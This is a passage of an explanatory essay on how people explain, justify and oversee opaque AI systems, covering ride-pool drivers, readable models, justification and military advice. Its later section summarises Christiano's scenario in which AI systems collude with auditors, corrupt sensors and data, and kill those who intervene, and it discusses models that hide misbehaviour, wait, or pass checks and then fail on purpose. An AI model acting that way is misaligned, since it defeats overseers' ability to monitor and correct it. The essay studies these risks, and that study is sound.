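Some workers have to explain a system's decisions without having received an explanation themselves. Sohn, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Frontstage Mediation Work*, interviewed 16 drivers at Shucle, a South Korean ride-pooling service run by Hyundai Motor Group. Its software decides which passengers share a vehicle, the route, and the order of the stops, and changes the plan as new requests come in. A detour that shortens passengers' combined journey time may annoy a passenger already on board, who then asks the driver about it.

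The drivers had little training in how the software made these decisions and no access to its reasoning, so they improvised explanations. One told passengers that the route had changed because someone else had joined, and another said it was "the most efficient route overall". Passengers could check the first explanation when the new passenger got in. The second stated the software's objective, but the driver could not know whether this detour served it.

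Drivers couldn't easily admit that they didn't know the answer. Passengers' ratings of each trip counted towards the drivers' evaluations, and an unconvincing answer could make passengers distrust the driver. Shucle's passengers therefore got more satisfying answers that may have been wrong, whereas the nurses in Arkansas, by blaming the computer, had at least made it clear that they couldn't explain the formula.

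Drivers also anticipated complaints and apologised for delays they hadn't caused. Some took shortcuts or let people out near the official stop, and one described speeding to make up lost time. The software's records might show that a driver had left the route but not why, so the company would have trouble learning which of its decisions caused problems.

Sohn and colleagues did not interview passengers. They also did not compare the drivers' explanations with how the software actually made decisions, so their study does not show how often the drivers were right. The interviews took place within two years of the service's 2021 launch, and the software may have changed since.

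### Designs that helped

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues came across one useful design while trying to measure something else. In their third experiment, 1,000 people priced all the flats before they knew there would be a model, then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers wanted to calculate the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance to the model's prediction that a person moves:

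$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{model's prediction} - \text{first estimate}|}$$

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of 0.5. The average weight was about the same for the visible two-fact formula as for the hidden eight-fact one. But people who saw a formula were no longer worse at correcting the prediction for the three-bathroom flat. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think pricing the flats first made people look at each one properly. But they didn't randomly assign people to price the flats before or after seeing the prediction, so other differences between the experiments could have contributed.

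The fourth experiment tested a second design more directly by showing half of its 800 participants a warning when a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning made people correct the model more, and with it, those who saw the formula no longer did significantly worse than those who didn't. The researchers knew which flats were unusual because they had invented them. A lender would need another program to detect unusual applicants, and staff might start to ignore its warnings if there were too many.

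Other methods also make people think before they agree. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which prompting people to deliberate reduced over-reliance, although they liked these systems less. An employer that chooses software by asking recruiters which version they prefer may therefore choose one that encourages over-reliance. The paper also cites evidence that showing people sources helps them reject a language model's wrong answers, whereas explanations can simply make them rely on the model more. According to Marusich and colleagues, a 2025 comparison found that a permanent disclaimer tended to improve people's judgement of when to rely on a language model, while other methods reduced over-reliance but slowed people down.

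Dividing the work so that a person doesn't review every decision may work better still. In one experiment in the 2024 analysis, an AI classified the images on which it estimated it would be more accurate than a person, and passed the rest to people. Together they reached 84% accuracy, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. The kidney Arbitrator divides cases in a similar way.

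Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate a similar rule would have been on their visual puzzles. The rule accepted the AI's answer when the AI's top choice was well ahead of its second, and otherwise used the person's answer. It would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% when people saw the AI's probabilities and made every decision themselves. The calculation used answers already collected, so the rule still needs a trial with new people.

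Dividing the work doesn't always help. In another experiment from the 2024 analysis, summaries that an AI drafted and people edited scored 5.5 out of 7, while those that people wrote from scratch scored 5.8.

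## The dispute over whether understanding each action is enough

Adding an explanation often did little to help people catch a system's mistakes, and writers draw opposite conclusions from these results. Some want to replace opaque systems with readable ones, while others would rely on tests and good reasons instead of explanations. They also disagree about whether an operator who can account for every action understands enough.

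### Replacing opaque models with readable ones

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks operators need to be able to read the whole model whenever its decisions can seriously harm people. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues roughly as follows:

1. If the data consist of meaningful facts, such as a person's age, a readable model can usually be about as accurate as an opaque one.
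2. A post hoc explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in places, because a perfectly faithful one could replace the model.
3. Wrong explanations can do serious harm in decisions about jail, medicine or credit.
4. Organisations should therefore use readable models for such decisions.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It takes in more than 130 facts. An algorithm called CORELS produced three rules that were about as accurate on records from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

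$$\text{share of cases it gets wrong} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

If λ is 0.01, a rule stays on the list only if it removes mistakes in at least 1% of cases.

A short list is also easier to use correctly. If clerks mistype one answer in a hundred, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three. A judge reading the three rules can see that they leave out how serious the current charge is. COMPAS leaves it out too, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

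Rudin argues that many fields probably have accurate short lists. A limited set of records can't settle which model is best, so many different models will fit it almost equally well. If there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) also cites evidence that models of tabular data can be accurate without being opaque. But the argument is weaker for Go, where a program can play millions more games to find out which move is better. Rudin concedes that some field may need an opaque model, but by 2018 had not encountered that need in work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance.

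Rudin argues that if a post hoc explanation differs from the model's output in a tenth of cases, nobody can trust either. This objection is partly overstated, because an operator can run both and see where they differ. The bigger problem is that an explanation can match the model's outputs while relying on different factors. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

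People can read a whole model and still not understand its effects, as the UK's liver score showed. Still, a readable model is the better choice if it is equally accurate. Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable one exists. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable ones are. Organisations would then at least have to measure accuracy for each system instead of relying on a general argument about it.

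### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, agree with Rudin that post hoc explanations fail, and favour simple models where feasible. But they doubt that simple models can handle images, free text or full health records. For systems that use such data, they want a justification instead of an explanation.

They first argue that trust doesn't require understanding. Doctors trust paracetamol to relieve pain without fully knowing how it works. People generally trust medicines because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them. Understanding doesn't guarantee trust either. Babic and colleagues imagine a fully transparent and otherwise fair queue for kidneys, with one odd rule that cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. Anyone who understood this queue would trust it less.

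Babic and colleagues distinguish a *motivating reason*, which moves someone to act, from a *normative reason*, which counts in favour of the act. Suppose a man gives blood because he wants a free test for an infection. His motive explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone at risk. Similarly, an appeal court usually examines the reasons a trial judge gave, not what the judge was really thinking. They conclude that a patient near the bottom of a kidney queue is entitled to good reasons for being there, and that people can trust a reliable system whose decisions have such reasons.

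Peters (2024) argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that it can be rational to trust the work of scientists who sort data by hand, even though irrelevant details can influence them without their noticing.

A good intention is not enough to justify a system. In one of Babic and colleagues' examples, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and turns away Black patients four times as often as White ones. The policy may still be sound if the White patients really are sicker, but it may not be if the hospital's tests tend to miss illness in Black patients. The hospital can investigate which is the case without understanding how any model works.

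The comparison with medicine applies only to systems that have been through something like a clinical trial. Luo and colleagues ran such a trial on their cooling controller, but employers can rarely do the same for hiring software. A medicine also stays the same after its trial, whereas Talenteria updates its software about once a month.

The red sports car also creates a problem for the argument. If the queue were opaque, a patient who drove one could receive an excellent justification, based on medical need and expected survival, and never learn that the car had counted against them. If one patient in 200 drives such a car, the rule lowers the average patient's chances by only 0.05%, so people are unlikely to notice it in the totals and would have to test for it or find it in the model. The EU's highest court requires companies to explain the procedure "actually applied", and a good reason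 that played no part in the decision would not meet that standard.

*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) accepts that post hoc methods cannot supply anyone's reasons, but concludes that their output is better understood as causal explanations. A patient with a red sports car would need a causal explanation.

### Accurate systems in careless hands

Some philosophers, such as Durán and Jongsma, give accuracy even more weight. They argue that doctors can be justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose from a reliable AI system without an explanation. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) replies that even if only results matter, accuracy alone does not determine them, because people usually make the final decision and may follow the system too much or too little.

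Buijsman cites an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 candidates with an AI's help. Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate did worse than those whose AI was 75% accurate, apparently because they made less effort. In another experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake with help from an AI that was 86% accurate. They got 53.9% right, compared with 55.5% for people without help, because they usually kept their own answer when the AI disagreed.

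Explanations also matter after a decision. Someone can correct a wrong date of birth without knowing how a system works, but they need to know its reasoning to dispute it. Buijsman adds arguments that don't depend on results, including Vredenburgh's view that people need explanations to pursue their own interests within a system of rules.

Buijsman admits that current methods rarely give people the understanding they need, and that if an opaque system improves results, those results are no argument against it. Buijsman proposes changing what the system does so that a person can explain the final decision without referring to the system.

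| Setting | What the opaque system does | What a person can explain |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | Suggests possible diagnoses and useful tests | The diagnosis, from the test results |
| Breast cancer screening | Checks scans independently of a radiologist, and either can send a patient for more tests | The final diagnosis, from the further tests |
| Insurance claims | Pays high-scoring claims and passes the rest to staff, without advice | Every rejection |

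This is a practical way to use an opaque system, but explaining every rejection doesn't make the whole process fair. Suppose two groups of customers each submit 100 equally good claims. The software immediately pays 80 claims from the first group and 50 from the second. Staff review the rest and reject a tenth of them, so the first group gets two rejections and the second gets five. Staff can explain all seven, but not why the software sent them more claims from the second group. The company would have to compare the groups to discover the difference, as Amsterdam did with its welfare applicants.

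### Systems that somebody chose

Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, argues that no system is wholly opaque. People build software for a purpose and decide that it is good enough to use, so they must have a reason for that decision, and others can ask for the reason. An advertising company may not know why its software showed someone a particular advert, but it knows why it keeps paying for the software. Kroll concludes that when outsiders can't understand a system, the cause is the power of the people who control it.

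Kroll recommends examining both how people designed a system and what it does in use. Investigators should ask who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected, and how they know that the system meets the requirements. Aircraft engineers start from *invariants*, properties that must always hold. For example, moving the pilot's control must move the correct part of the wing. To ensure this, they may install several motors in case one fails. They also write an *assurance case*, a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that the system works as intended.

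COMPAS and Arkansas's home-care formula both fit Kroll's account well. According to Rudin, COMPAS's documentation suggests that people could follow the system if the company published it. Kroll also argues that engineers can make any system reproducible, even one that uses randomness. By that argument, Talenteria could have given identical CVs identical scores.

Kroll values ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS because it found that the system wrongly rated Black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as White arrestees. Rudin criticizes the investigation over the claim that COMPAS used race. Both can be right, since error rates show how a system treats different groups but not how it calculates its scores.

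Kroll's argument is weaker when the builders had no good reasons to disclose. Kroll concedes that people too often apply machine learning to data without considering what the result is for, and calls this malpractice. Careful builders can also be surprised. KataGo's developers knew its purpose, designed its training and could measure how often it won, but they did not know that it misjudged large rings of stones. Kroll's questions help establish who should be held responsible for a system, but knowing the answers may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new situation.

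### Checking results in a world too complex to follow

In *Advisor games*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a more ambitious reason for wanting people to understand AI systems. He argues that if users can follow and evaluate a system's reasons, it is "much harder for things to go terribly wrong".

Christiano proposes a test of whether a system is understandable in this sense. Two AI advisers each recommend a decision to a person. One adviser's goal is for the person to do well, and the other's is for the person to do badly. The person doesn't know which is which, but can question both before choosing. The system passes if the person does well no matter how clever the hostile adviser is.

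Christiano admits that the test has a serious defect, because the person can choose correctly without learning why the decision is good. Suppose the person already trusts a certain program, and the friendly adviser simply runs it. If the hostile adviser claims that the program gives a different answer, the person can ask both for their results halfway through the calculation, then halfway through the part where they differ, and so on. Even in a calculation with a million steps, about 20 questions will lead to a single step that the person can check to see which adviser is right. Christiano suggests several repairs but finds none very satisfactory.

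Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) imagines a future in which people stop following the reasons for AI systems' decisions and check only the results. The systems come to run factories, manage investments and design weapons. People can no longer judge a factory design or an argument for an investment, so they look at profits, products and the results of war games.

Some systems cheat, such as a financial adviser that puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme or a factory that colludes with its auditors. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the city's communications so that all seems well. People respond sensibly by penalising frauds that come to light later, auditing the auditors and adding more cameras. These fixes work, and life improves for most people.

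Meanwhile the economy becomes too complex to follow. Factories mostly make parts for other factories. Inspectors can trace a machine along the supply chain without learning what it is for, and they have to ask another AI whether a factory makes consumer goods or weapons. AI systems also run the checks. Eventually machines disable the sensors, replace their data with good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

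An operator in this scenario might get a sensible reason for each shipment and still not know what all the shipments were for. That part of the scenario has small precedents. For example, Claudius, the agent that ran Anthropic's office shop, had a plausible reason for many of its discounts while the shop lost money. It is conjecture that systems trained to avoid trouble would instead learn to prevent reports of trouble, and would attack the sensors once they could succeed.

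Christiano discussed this step in a recorded talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023). If people penalise an AI for breaking a server, it may learn to leave servers alone, or to avoid only the damage that people would notice and penalise. Both lessons fit the training, and Christiano said it was unclear which a system would learn. Christiano called the talk's conclusions speculative, with a likelihood of "tens of percent", and expected clear experimental evidence to appear first if the danger was real. The 2021 story also assumes that making AI do what people want is harder than Christiano expected, and that countries can't compete without AI.

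An audience member questioned why it matters so much whether people understand these systems. Christiano agreed that not understanding them isn't bad in itself, since most people already have little idea how an Amazon warehouse works and trust that somebody does. In the imagined future, however, no person would understand the systems, so people would have to train them by their results and rely on other AI systems to catch bad behaviour.

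Another listener asked why a system would keep trying more dangerous things. Christiano replied that it probably wouldn't escalate steadily, because people would catch and penalise the smaller attempts. If so, an end to small incidents could mean either that the systems had become safe or that they had learned to wait.

A third objection was that a system could treat people's rewards as evidence of what they want, and remain unsure what that is, instead of pursuing the rewards themselves. Christiano answered that this would depend on the system's initial assumptions and how it interpreted the evidence, but did not claim to have settled the question.

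### Advice its users would not have chosen

Understanding may also mean giving up some of a system's value. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, the philosopher Thomas Simpson uses the move to argue that part of the value of a superior system lies in decisions its users would not have made. He calls this quality "unpredictable brilliance".

Simpson imagines an AI that recommends plans to a military commander. Plans the commander's staff would have chosen anyway add little. The largest advantage comes from surprising plans, but these look wasteful or dangerous by the standards officers know. For example, the AI might recommend sending a tank into a town where an officer would send infantry, because it calculates that few enemy soldiers are nearby and that speed will decide who gets a bridge. If the commander accepts only plans officers can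 justify by their usual standards, the army loses that advantage.

Training with the system would give the commander a record of its performance, but Simpson points out that a real enemy adapts. The commander would still have to decide whether to trust a strange plan. Simpson concludes that responsibility would shift towards the people who test and authorise the system, and that commanders should follow its plans if their military knows that the plans work better. Surprising plans would also expose some soldiers to more danger, and perhaps no one could tell them why.

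Having a person approve every action would not solve this. Simpson describes an imaginary naval defence system that shoots at 1,000 targets in five seconds while an operator holds down a button. By holding it down, the operator approves every shot but has no time to judge any of them.

The weak point in Simpson's argument is that a blunder can look as surprising as a brilliant plan. Suppose ten of a system's recommendations surprise its operator, six of them good and four bad. Each good one gains 3 points. The table shows the total gain for three ways of responding, depending on how many points each bad one loses.

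| What the operator does | Each bad one costs 2 | Each bad one costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts all ten | +10 | −22 |
| Rejects all ten | 0 | 0 |
| Understands enough to reject three bad ones, but also rejects one good one | +13 | +5 |

If mistakes do little harm, an operator who rejects everything that lacks a full explanation gives up a real benefit. If mistakes do serious harm, rejecting everything is better than blind trust. Partial understanding gives the best result in both cases, and is worth much more when mistakes do serious harm.

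The disadvantage of waiting to understand an action may also be temporary, as it was for the grandmaster who understood AlphaZero's odd bishop move after seeing its calculations. A building manager can often wait for such an explanation, but a commander in battle may not be able to.

### Limits, tests and reversibility

An operator who can't understand a system may still be able to make its mistakes rarer or less harmful. Google put hard limits on its cooling controller for this reason. Limits reduce the damage from a bad decision, and tests give a better idea of how often the system is right. Trying a decision is less risky if the operator can undo it. The trials with Trane showed that all three methods suit cooling.

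Limits work only against harms that somebody has thought of and can describe, and few people would have thought to forbid Claudius's onion deal. A series of permitted actions can also add up to a loss, as the agent's discounts did.

Tests provide little evidence about situations they leave out. KataGo's record of wins, for example, gave little indication of how it would handle rings of stones. Christiano also warns in *Advisor games* that a model could do well on the data used to check it and deliberately fail later. More tests of the same kind would not expose such a model.

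To reverse a decision, people have to notice the mistake in time and be able to accept the consequences of correcting it. Arkansas could restore people's hours of care, but they had already gone months without them. A hospital can't use a kidney that has already deteriorated. In Christiano's story, people could still shut the factories down at first, but a country that did so alone would fall behind its rivals militarily.

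All three methods also need measurements that the system can't corrupt. An engineer who distrusts a cooling controller can put a separate thermometer in the pipe. By the end of Christiano's story, that is no longer possible, because machines built and installed the sensors and the network that carries their readings.
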